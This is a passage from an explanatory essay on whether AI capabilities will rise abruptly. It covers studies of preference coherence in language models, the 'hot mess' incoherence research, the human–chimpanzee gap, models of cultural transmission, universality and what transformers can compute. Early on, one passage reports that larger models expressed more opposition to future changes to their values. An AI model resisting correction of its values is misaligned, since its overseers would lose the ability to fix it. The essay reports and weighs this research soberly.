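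A simple calculation suggests that the decline in cycles needs no threshold. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking of the outcomes but reverses each comparison with probability *e*. The chance that three outcomes form a cycle is then *e*(1 − *e*). The error rate has to fall from 34% to 2.6%, or about 13-fold, to bring the cycle rate from 90% of its random level down to 10%, so the transition is broad. Part of the trend could also come from models reading the questions better. A weak model that always answers "A", whatever the options, looks indifferent once the researchers swap the order, and its preferences seem to appear when its answers start to depend on the options.

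Perfect coherence would be a yes-or-no property, but no model is close to it. 500 outcomes form over 20 million triples, so a 1% cycle rate would still leave about 200,000 contradictions.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that preferences guide decisions. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. In 20 small scenarios, the larger the model, the more it valued a situation according to its likely outcomes. This effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. The behavior resembles planning, but all these tests measure what models write when asked, and none required a model to carry out a plan.

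Two of the results are relevant to Soares's prediction about alignment. Larger models were more opposed to future changes to their values, as he would expect. But they were also more opposed to gaining power by force, although some capable models were exceptions. Both results were trends across models. Mazeika and colleagues did not find that models actively resist changes to their values.

Later studies confirm that consistency varies and can improve. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but substantially fewer in models that reasoned for longer. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that someone could use bets and money pumps to exploit models' inconsistent probabilities and preferences. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible goals, so passing consistency tests would not make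 it safe.

### Hot messes

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, suspects that coherence falls as intelligence rises. To test this, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) recruited 14 people with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organisations. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids being "a hot mess".

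Within each group (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. They also judged AI models to be much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. But the raters agreed far less about coherence than about intelligence, and Sohl-Dickstein suggests that people may find a clever creature's goals harder to recognise. The survey measures the opinions of a small group of similar people, so it is weak evidence about how AI will behave.

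Even if the pattern is real, it may not be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein notes that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its ability times the share of that ability it uses coherently. If ability grows tenfold while that share halves, effectiveness still grows fivefold. Jakub argues in *Notes on "The hot mess theory of AI misalignment"* that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. A reader's reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* spells out the premises the reassuring conclusion would need. These premises imply that more powerful agents can't harm weaker ones, but people harm less intelligent animals all the time.

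Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes follow no pattern scores 1.

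Failures became more random as models worked longer. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety questions, error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. This is only partly because hard questions take longer. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer ones were substantially more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence, which fits the improvement that Tak and colleagues found. A model that reasons at length without being told to may have lost track of the problem.

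Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the study, argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that the measure has little to do with what "coherence" ordinarily means.

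The critique's second point matters more here. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.6 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.4 to 0.15, its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, although the model has become both more accurate and less erratic. Error-incoherence can therefore rise while an agent gets steadily better at reaching its goals, so a rise is consistent with growing time horizons. Averaging several answers lowers error-incoherence quickly, because variance shrinks in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging 32 answers would reduce the 75% to about 9%. An agent that acts in the world often can't average over attempts, since it can't take back an action and try again.

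In replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the research team agreed that the name had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post were sloppy, and revised the post. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. They stood by the finding about task length, and argued that laboratories work hard to reduce errors but don't try to control whether the remaining errors are random or systematic.

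In an experiment that bears on whether the parts of agency arrive together, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps. The networks' loss fell along a smooth power law. The researchers did see a tipping point, but it came within single runs, when smaller networks lost the path and stopped making progress.

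According to the critique, this toy task is almost worthless as evidence about superintelligent AI, because the small networks failed from lack of ability rather than from having the wrong goal. A member of the team replied that trends in toy systems often hold all the way up to intelligent models. If this trend does, AI systems will have recognisable goals for some time before they can pursue them reliably over long projects.

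## What the gap between humans and chimpanzees shows

Soares's case for an abrupt change relies mainly on one natural example. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans have built reactors and spacecraft. Yudkowsky considers this strong evidence that intelligence has a threshold. His critics agree that the gap is huge, but they attribute it to what evolution happened to favour, or to the knowledge that people pass on to one another.

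### Similar brains, different results

A chimpanzee's brain has the same main parts as a human one. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no extra module for engineering. The main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* compares the cortex, the folded outer layer, across species. A human's cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper if flattened out, while a chimpanzee's would cover one sheet and a rat's would cover a postage stamp.

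The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted brain cells in many species and found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of its size. The total number of neurons cannot be all that matters, because an African elephant has about three times as many as a person, but only about a third as many in its cortex.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky bases his argument on how evolution works. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and each has to help the animals that carry it. Human brains evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, but they turned out to be capable of nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Yudkowsky concludes that some small changes to the design of a mind must make it capable in many domains at once. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less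 than 10% of the impact that humans have on their environment.

He sketches one way this could have happened. Chimpanzees may already have had perception, concepts and several kinds of memory, and humans may have added the ability to reflect on their own thoughts. If AI researchers found a similar missing part, they could then add processors to make the system a hundred times larger, which evolution could not do with a brain.

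### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless at engineering because evolution never selected them for it. Evolution favours whatever helps animals leave descendants at the time, so a trait that did not help before can change very quickly once it does. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for usefulness all the time, so usefulness should grow more steadily.

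AI Impacts similarly argues that it is unclear whether humans were much better than earlier hominids at what evolution rewarded, which was short-term physical and social success. Selection for human-like achievements from the start could probably have produced a human-like creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain, though one somewhat less capable than a human.

Christiano also puts a limit on how much the human example can prove. Let *q* be the chance that shifting selection would have produced such a leap even if intelligence has no threshold. Then the leap can multiply the odds of a threshold by at most 1/*q*:

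$$\frac{P(\text{threshold}\mid\text{leap})}{P(\text{no threshold}\mid\text{leap})} \le \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{P(\text{threshold})}{P(\text{no threshold})}$$

For example, someone who starts with a 25% belief in a threshold and sets *q* at 30% should end up no higher than 53%.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance because, in his view, Christiano argued that AI might turn out differently since evolution worked differently, but didn't derive a new relationship between design and ability. Yudkowsky accepted that selecting directly for generality should change that relationship somewhat, and that systems like GPT-3, which had broad but shallow abilities, might take a more gradual path than evolution did. But he thought that because evolution produced general intelligence without selecting for it directly, it still shows that such designs exist and that small steps can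 reach them.

He asked why no chimpanzees have got 10% of the way to the Moon, and why no other primate can drive a car with only ten times as many accidents as a human. The first question is weak because reaching the Moon, like crossing the Atlantic by air, is all or nothing. The second is better because driving skill comes in degrees. But evolution never selected for driving either, so Christiano's reply also applies to it.

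*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* defends Yudkowsky's inference. Because evolution can only take small genetic steps, a rapid rise in ability means that some small steps bring large gains. A search that aims directly at ability would favour the steps that raise it most, so it might be more likely than evolution to find them. The essay still treats the human case as only weak evidence for a jump. A reply suggests that evolution began selecting for intelligence late and then made continuous progress, which looks fast only on an evolutionary timescale.

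### Could developers overlook something too?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always selected for the ability to accumulate culture. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more useful. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance and the second 30%, which makes the chance that both hold 15% if they are independent. But he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the claims are hard to state precisely and cover a small part of the question.

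On the first claim, Ngo considers why other animals have so little culture. He assigns a 40% probability to the idea that culture isn't very useful until a species has other skills, and 45% to the idea that it would have been useful but was hard for evolution to select for. Language, for instance, needs both a speaker and a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker. He assigns the remaining 15% to cultural skills being too complex to evolve easily. Only the second explanation clearly favours Christiano.

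On the other claim, Ngo points out that researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. If computing power grows while a good idea goes unused, the idea may bring a larger jump when somebody tries it. Developers may also be unable to select for exactly what they want. They train systems on whatever they can measure and hope that the skills carry over, so the skills they want may arise only indirectly, as happened in evolution.

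One objection to Ngo is that Christiano can be right as long as developers keep judging AI systems by how useful they are, even if developers are no cleverer than evolution. Written reasoning partly tests this, because it was a fairly simple idea that developers were slow to train models to use. It brought a ten-month jump and a steeper trend on Epoch AI's index, a far smaller change than the leap from chimpanzees to humans.

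### When copied knowledge survives

The rival explanation is that people are more capable than chimpanzees mainly because they build on what others have learned. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, notes that the leap came long after the two lineages separated and is still accelerating. Early humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics, but they had nobody to teach them.

Knowledge can build up only if it survives from one generation to the next. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, calculated how faithfully animals must copy one another for a skill to last. Let *x* be the share of a generation that has the skill, and let *p* be the fidelity, the chance that a youngster picks up the skill from a skilled adult. If each youngster learns from one adult chosen at random, the share in the next generation is *px*. Copying is never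 perfect, so the skill dies out. With a fidelity of 90%, a skill that everyone has at first falls to 35% of the population after ten generations and 0.5% after fifty.

Now suppose each youngster tries to learn from *n* adults. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *px*, and the youngster misses the skill only if all of them fail. The share in the next generation is therefore

$$x' = 1 - (1 - px)^n$$

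While the skill is rare, this is roughly *npx*, so *np* is the multiplication factor. Enquist and colleagues prove that the skill can persist if and only if *np* is greater than 1. The critical fidelity is 50% with two teachers and 10% with ten.

The next table assumes two teachers and a large population. The last column treats the spread of each new skill as a chain reaction that starts with one inventor.

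| Fidelity | Multiplication factor | Share who have the skill in the long run | Chance that a new skill catches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 1.1 | 33% | 18% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 56% | 31% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 94% | 64% |

The threshold is exact, but the share rises continuously from zero, like the largest cluster in a random graph. The share passes 10% at a fidelity of 51% and 90% at 76%. A skill's lifespan changes more sharply. In simulated groups of 30 to 100 animals, Enquist and colleagues found that a small increase in fidelity turned short-lived skills into virtually permanent ones, and that the effect was stronger in larger groups.

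### When knowledge accumulates

People can improve and combine skills only if the skills last long enough. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) studies this by simulating a group that starts with two of ten possible basic skills. At each step, the group invents a basic skill, combines two skills, modifies one or loses one. The model uses the loss rate as a stand-in for copying fidelity, because better copying makes losses rarer.

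After 5,000 steps, complex culture had developed only in groups where at most half of all steps were losses. Lewis and Laland report a large jump in complexity as the loss rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Taken separately, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in complexity and the combination rate explained 30%. The rate of new inventions had no significant effect.

Much of this result follows from simple bookkeeping. Once the group has all ten basic skills, invention has nothing to add. From then on, the average change in the number of skills per step is about

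$$G = r_{\text{combine}} + r_{\text{modify}} - r_{\text{lose}}$$

Culture keeps growing only if people combine and modify skills faster than they lose them. If 10% of steps go to invention, growth (*G*) reaches zero at a loss rate of 0.45. After 5,000 steps, the group should have roughly 500 skills at a loss rate of 0.4, 1,500 at 0.3 and 2,500 at 0.2. Growth increases in proportion to how far the loss rate is below the threshold, so the jump that Lewis and Laland describe arises partly because they tested loss rates only in steps of 0.1. The formula also fits a case in which culture levelled off at a loss rate of 0.4 because 30% of steps went to invention, which left too few for combining and modifying skills.

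A true jump is possible if social learning is hard to get started. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026) describes conditions in which social learning is stable when common but cannot spread when rare, because there is little worth copying until many others copy too. The population then has two stable states, like a shallow lake that can be either clear or murky. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports simulations with a similar barrier. Cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity passed 85% if most individuals already learned from others, but it required nearly 100% if most began by learning alone, although the model's assumptions may exaggerate this.

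It is unknown whether humans and chimpanzees are on opposite sides of such a threshold. Researchers have documented 39 chimpanzee traditions, such as ways of using tools and grooming, but as of 2012 Lewis and Laland knew of no measurements of typical copying fidelity in different species.

Laboratory experiments give the theory some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews studies in which people passed designs for paper aeroplanes, hand axes and baskets along a chain. Improvements were more likely to accumulate in larger groups and when people could teach or talk to one another. But in *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) argue that traditions can last without faithful copying if people tend to change what they learn in the same direction. Some improvements also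 accumulate without anything like human teaching. According to *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, pigeons improve their flight routes over successive generations, and simple simulated navigators can do the same.

### Toddlers and apes

If culture explains the gap, young children should outperform apes mainly at learning from others. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. According to the reference page *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, children and chimpanzees both scored 0.68 on tasks about objects, space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration, the children did about twice as well as the apes.

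This is evidence against the idea that humans start life with a large advantage in all kinds of thinking. Adults might still have such an advantage without culture, since the test compared children whose brains were still developing with apes, many of which were much older. The children had also learned a good deal of language, so the test could not separate inborn ability from early teaching.

Culture is also a poor explanation of intelligence in other animals. Holekamp and Miikkulainen argue that a theory of how general intelligence evolved should account for every species that has it, and they find the cultural hypothesis of limited use. Culture could still explain why humans became so much more capable than other animals. Brain size and culture may also have reinforced each other, since a larger brain can learn more from others and a richer culture makes a larger brain more worthwhile.

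### What each explanation predicts for AI

If brain size was decisive, making an AI model three or four times larger might be enough to cross the threshold. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to 1.8 trillion, by an unofficial estimate, in GPT-4 about four years later. That equals about six such enlargements, or one every eight months, so at that pace AI would cross a threshold as wide as the difference in brain size within a year. But the models improved over several enlargements, and no single one produced a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. AI Impacts adds that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a lot of it before AI reached human level.

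If humans have a component that chimpanzees lack, AI might improve suddenly when researchers discover its equivalent. This version of the argument best supports Yudkowsky's view, but it doesn't give forecasters anything to measure. The component may also be related to universality (the ability to do everything that systems of some class can do), which is a separate argument.

If culture explains the human leap, much of that leap shouldn't recur in AI, because AI systems learn from a vast store of human knowledge from the start. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI. Quintin Pope goes further in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* and argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, whereas developers can carry data and methods over from one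 model to the next.

AI systems could still build a culture of their own, and copying fidelity would hardly limit them, since computers can copy models and files exactly. Agents might learn unreliably from each other's notes, but if each agent read the notes of a thousand others, a lesson would need a fidelity of only 0.1% to survive. Telling good lessons from bad ones would be harder, because false beliefs would spread just as easily.

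AI might also get past a limit on human culture. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* shows in a model that knowledge stops accumulating when it becomes too hard for each generation to learn. Copying a trained AI system avoids most of that learning. So if today's agents lose most of what they learn at the end of each job, a way to keep it could bring rapid gains. At first, however, the new knowledge would add little to what people already know, whereas the first humans to accumulate culture started with almost none.

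### How much one case can support

Humans and chimpanzees are two living species, not successive stages of one lineage. Their ancestors split six or seven million years ago, and all the species in between have died out. Yudkowsky himself describes *Homo erectus* as a slightly worse human. According to Lewis and Laland, *erectus* or a close relative was making symmetrical hand axes by 1.8 million years ago, when hominins were also spreading beyond Africa. Wooden spears, possibly with flint flakes, appear around 300,000 years ago, and much more varied tools between 45,000 and 35,000 years ago. This record suggests a long series of intermediate achievements, which a comparison with living chimpanzees leaves out.

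Many things also changed together in the human lineage, including brain size, language, tools and group size, and with only one case it is very hard to separate their effects. The case is also subject to a selection effect, because only a species that has developed science can ask how it did so. We would see the same history whether the human leap was likely or took an extraordinary run of luck. The example proves that minds like ours are possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how easily a search will find them.

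The gap is also poor evidence about speed. Yudkowsky treats the past 10,000 years, in which people went from early farming to building AI, as a very short time, equivalent to about a month of AI development. The arithmetic works if one compares shares of history. Ten thousand years is about 0.14% of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and 0.14% of seventy years of AI research is about five weeks. But 10,000 years is also about 400 human generations. If a new generation of AI models arrives every four months, 400 of them would take 133 years.

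## Whether general intelligence is all or nothing

If humans have something that chimpanzees lack, it may be generality. Some writers think a mind either can learn to understand anything or can't, with nothing in between, so AI would change abruptly when it acquired this ability. They take the idea from computer science, where a similar all-or-nothing property exists.

### Universal computers

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a short list of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that other machine. Computer scientists call such a system universal, or Turing-complete. According to Wolfram Science, a universal system can emulate any other, so its behaviour can be just as complex. Nobody has found a method of calculation that a universal machine can't carry out,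 given enough time and memory.

Very simple systems can be universal computers. A computer whose only instruction is "subtract this number from that one, and jump to another line if the result is negative" is universal if it has enough memory. So is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

Two universal machines can still differ enormously in speed and memory. In the 1960s Minsky proved that a machine with just two counters is universal, although it can only add one to a counter, subtract one, or check for zero. It can store three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* in one counter by setting it to 2^*a* × 3^*b* × 5^*c*. If all three numbers are 100, the counter is at 30^100, which has 148 digits. To raise the first number to 101, the machine has to double the counter, one unit at a time. That would take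 more than 10^130 years at a billion steps a second, while a laptop does the same addition in about a billionth of a second.

A laptop falls short of universality only because its memory is finite. A two-counter machine passes the universality threshold, but it is useless in practice.

### The jump to universality

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people have crossed such thresholds repeatedly, and he calls each crossing a "jump to universality". Number systems are one example. Writing a million in tally marks takes a million strokes. Roman numerals are shorter, but their largest basic symbol stands for 1,000, so much larger numbers need a long row of Ms or new symbols. In the Indian system, which most of the world now uses, a digit's value depends on its position, so ten symbols are enough to write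 any whole number. Computers made a similar jump. Charles Babbage set out to mechanise the calculation of mathematical tables and ended up designing a universal computer.

Deutsch thinks human thought made this jump too. *Book Review*, a summary of his book, explains that he attributes all progress to the search for good explanations, which account for what people observe and are hard to vary. Physics Today's *The Beginning of Infinity* describes the book's theme as reason's universality and unlimited ability to solve problems when it seeks explanations. In Deutsch's view, people can in principle understand anything that any mind could, so an AI could surpass them only in speed and memory.

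If general intelligence is all or nothing, AI has a threshold to cross but no higher level to reach afterwards, and systems past the threshold differ only in speed and memory. This offers limited reassurance, because those differences can be very large, as they are between a laptop and a two-counter machine.

Universality is always relative to some class of tasks. Positional numerals, for example, can express every whole number but need further rules to express fractions or the square root of −1. It is hard to check whether people are universal explainers, because nobody has defined what is explainable as exactly as computer scientists have defined what is computable. We also wouldn't notice if there were ideas that no human could conceive.

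The historical jumps also took a long time. Indian mathematicians had rules for calculating with zero by the seventh century, and Fibonacci promoted the system in Europe in 1202, but some European bookkeepers were still using Roman numerals in the sixteenth century. Babbage designed his machine in the 1830s, but nobody built a universal computer until the 1940s.

### A core of general intelligence

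Yudkowsky's version of the argument rests on his idea of deep problem-solving patterns, a core that works in almost any field once a mind has it, rather than on a formal definition. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he denied that a system with 19 of 20 crucial insights must have 95% of the final system's ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little new technology to what already existed, but it broke the trend in computer Go.

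Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, argues for a sharper threshold in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis claims that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, much as a computer either is or isn't universal. In this view, people can form a mental model of any mathematical object, and can treat a complicated system as a single new object, as when they think of a mass of traders as a market. Limited memory holds people back, but Ruthenis considers this a matter of degree, which pen and paper can relieve. Ruthenis argues that any agent in a world too big to fit in its mind would also need to be able to model any object, because it can't know in advance what kinds it will have to understand.

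In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a reader objects that computers have been Turing-complete for decades without becoming intelligent, even though programmers have combined them with planning methods in many ways. The reader adds that practical approximations of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of the world, haven't brought a matching leap in results. Ruthenis replies that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite, and that general intelligence also needs a planning algorithm that can use any model the system builds, including models of things it has never encountered.

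That reply weakens the analogy. Turing-completeness is binary because mathematicians proved that all universal machines can imitate one another, and there is no such proof for planning algorithms. A planner could use some unfamiliar models well and others poorly.

Another reader suggests comparing intelligence to the sum of a geometric series, which gives the neutron count in a nuclear pile below its critical point. The sum grows a great deal before that point, so GPT-4 would not have to score zero for general intelligence.

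Ruthenis predicts that without a threshold, animals would have more varied kinds of intelligence, and octopuses would succeed through plans that people couldn't understand. But people seem able to work out why any animal does what it does. A critic answers that people once found animals and the rest of nature as baffling as any other species did, and came to understand them through work that accumulated over a long time. That history fits a gradual account about as well as it fits a threshold.

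Ruthenis allows that crossing the threshold might have no immediate effect. The general component might at first have little computing power, and older habits might often override it, just as modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built cities. But Ruthenis worries that developers might accidentally produce general intelligence while training a model far larger than necessary. The system could then go from barely general to superhuman within a few steps of a single training run.

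### Christiano's reply

In his 2018 essay, Christiano argues that designers will get universality early, in a weak form. Designers make whatever is most useful, so if universality is extremely valuable, they will accept a system that is slow, expensive or bad at other things in order to have it. The first universal systems should therefore be much weaker than people and improve from there. This differs from picturing early AI as a human with a handicap that shrinks to nothing, in which case AI would become universal just as it reached human level.

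The argument fails if universality depends on a secret ingredient that more money or time can't replace. Christiano thinks this is unlikely because technology has rarely worked that way. He also believed that researchers in 2018 could have built AI that would learn without limit if given enough time. He thought they hadn't because it would have been extremely slow and universality wasn't important for performance.

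Yudkowsky found it very plausible that generality would first appear in a system simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he didn't see why such a system would stay weak for long. Its developers might give it a hundred times more computing power as soon as they saw what it could do. It could also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic.

Suppose the first universal system works a thousand times more slowly than a person, and its speed doubles every six months. It will take about five years to match a person's speed. If its developers can immediately make it a hundred times faster by adding hardware, only a tenfold gap remains, and the wait falls to about 20 months. A small laboratory with a cheap prototype might find a hundred times more hardware, but a company that already uses most of its computing capacity on its best model could not do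 so quickly. The wait therefore depends on how much hardware is idle or in other uses when the discovery comes.

### One core or many pieces

Hanson doubts that general intelligence has a core. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that a mind is powerful mainly because it contains many separate pieces of knowledge and specialised tools, most of which help only a little. On this view, progress resembles economic growth, in which many small innovations add up and no single one transforms everything. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's essay as reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones. However, Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

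One toy model can represent all three views. Suppose a complete mind needs 1,000 pieces.

- **No core (Hanson):** Each piece is useful by itself, so ability rises by 0.1% of the total with each one.
- **A hidden core (Yudkowsky):** Ten of the pieces form a core, and the rest are useless without all ten. If developers find the pieces in random order, they will complete the core at around piece 910 on average. About 91% of full ability then arrives at once.
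- **A core that developers look for first (Christiano):** The system starts to work after ten pieces, with 1% of its eventual ability, and improves gradually.

A core that makes up 1% of a mind could produce an enormous jump in ability or a negligible one, depending on when developers find it. Today's AI is useful, so if a core is still missing, the other pieces must be useful without it. If they are half as useful without the core as with it, the larger jump shrinks to about 45% of full ability.

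AI Impacts considers a related argument that intelligence might be one simple algorithm. Evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and some people can imagine that the mental moves needed to play Go would be enough for most other thinking. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused large jumps. Deep learning may also already be the algorithm, in which case the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments, which could be gradual.

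The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. If one program needs 100 games to reach a certain standard at an unfamiliar game and another needs 10 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure, even if both eventually play equally well. Efficiency comes in degrees, so this definition has no natural point at which intelligence begins. It also takes into account how much practice a system needs, which universality does not, since a universal learner could need more practice than anyone could give it.

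### What transformers can compute

Mathematicians know a good deal about universality in transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, it can do no more consecutive steps of calculation on a long problem than on a short one.

Suppose five different coins lie under five cups, and someone keeps swapping the cups. A person can follow the coins by updating the arrangement after each swap. But a transformer that answers immediately can't reliably follow arbitrarily long sequences of swaps, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The task becomes easy if the transformer is allowed to write down the arrangement after every swap.

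Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of intermediate steps it may write. If *n* is the length of the input and *t* is the number of steps, their main result is

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

TIME(*t*) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) is the set that transformers can solve by writing *t* steps. The tilde means the formula omits logarithmic factors. So a transformer can do in *t* written steps whatever a Turing machine can do in *t* steps, and a Turing machine can simulate the transformer without taking vastly longer.

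The proof of the first half shows how to build such a transformer. Each step the transformer writes records one action of the Turing machine, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the tape symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, then looks for the last time the machine was there.

| Steps the transformer may write | What it can solve | Steps for an input of 1,000 symbols |
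|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit a fixed number of parallel stages | 0 |
| About log *n* | Little more | About 10 |
| About *n* | Any task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups | About 1,000 |
| About *n*² | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets | About 1 million |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in such a time | Depends on the power |
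| Unlimited | Anything computable | No limit |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews the work behind the last row. Transformers thus become universal once there is no limit on how much they can write, but their power grows in stages as the limit is raised.

These results don't settle whether AI has general intelligence. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that they show suitable internal settings exist, but not that training will find them. The limits on transformers that answer at once concern inputs of unlimited length and depend on unproven conjectures. As of August 2026, nobody had proved that fixed-depth circuits of the relevant kind are weaker than ordinary computers. Kolaitis and Sengupta also note that real models can handle only a limited amount of text, such as 256,000 tokens. Even a universal computer needs a program, so a transformer that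 can imitate any machine may still not have learned to do anything useful.

The history of written reasoning gives some idea of how abrupt such a crossing is in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal cite papers from 2021 and 2022 in which researchers improved models' results by letting them write out intermediate steps. The first models trained specifically to reason this way came out in 2024 and brought the ten-month jump and steeper trend on Epoch AI's index. Models could therefore write out intermediate steps at least two years before they learned to use them well. Most of the benefit came from training, which can improve gradually.

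### Which side today's systems are on

Today's AI agents can run programs and save files, so they can use a universal computer. If they are still below some threshold of generality, the missing part must be something like Ruthenis's planning algorithm.

Current AI systems have very uneven abilities. They excel at well-specified professional tasks and hard mathematics, but do badly on month-long assignments and struggle to design useful evaluations.

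Ruthenis's 2023 account of language models could explain this pattern. A model that reads "vulpnftj = −1" can work out 3 + vulpnftj, although it has almost certainly never seen that name before. Ruthenis attributes this to a ready-made procedure with a blank for the variable's name, and suggests that models have similar procedures at every level, up to "do mathematical reasoning". Such a system would excel where people have left many examples and fail where it needed a new kind of procedure. Ruthenis also thought that models' ideas seemed stale, but was judging models several generations older than today's.

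Christiano's argument explains the same pattern differently. If designers obtain universality early, the first universal systems should be weak in many areas and improve at different rates in each. A reader of Ruthenis's essay asks what we would expect to see if the threshold were so low that neural networks had crossed it by about 1995. We might expect roughly what has happened since, and nobody would have noticed the crossing even though the threshold was real. On Hanson's or Chollet's view, uneven ability is normal and there is no general threshold for AI to cross.

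Giving a system more time and memory should help to tell these accounts apart. A universal system fails only because it lacks time, memory or information, so its success should keep rising as it gets more of them. A system below the threshold should stop improving on some problems however long it works. A test with fixed time and memory can't distinguish the two, and even a plateau might only mean that the system uses its extra time badly.

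Researchers could also remove a scientific field from a model's training data, then give the model the problems that led people to invent the field. Ruthenis thinks a fair test of this kind should be possible but hard to design. If the missing ideas are close to what the model already knows, it might succeed merely by combining ideas it already has. If they are far from what it knows, most people would fail a similar test too, even though Ruthenis counts people as generally intelligent.

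## When AI research can sustain its own growth

AI systems don't need to be fully general to do AI research, so a self-improving loop could start whichever account of generality is right. I. J. Good thought such a loop would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but economists who have since modeled it find that it might not. Each improvement in AI makes more research possible, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas to find. Growth can sustain itself only if the added research capacity outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

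### The growth equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

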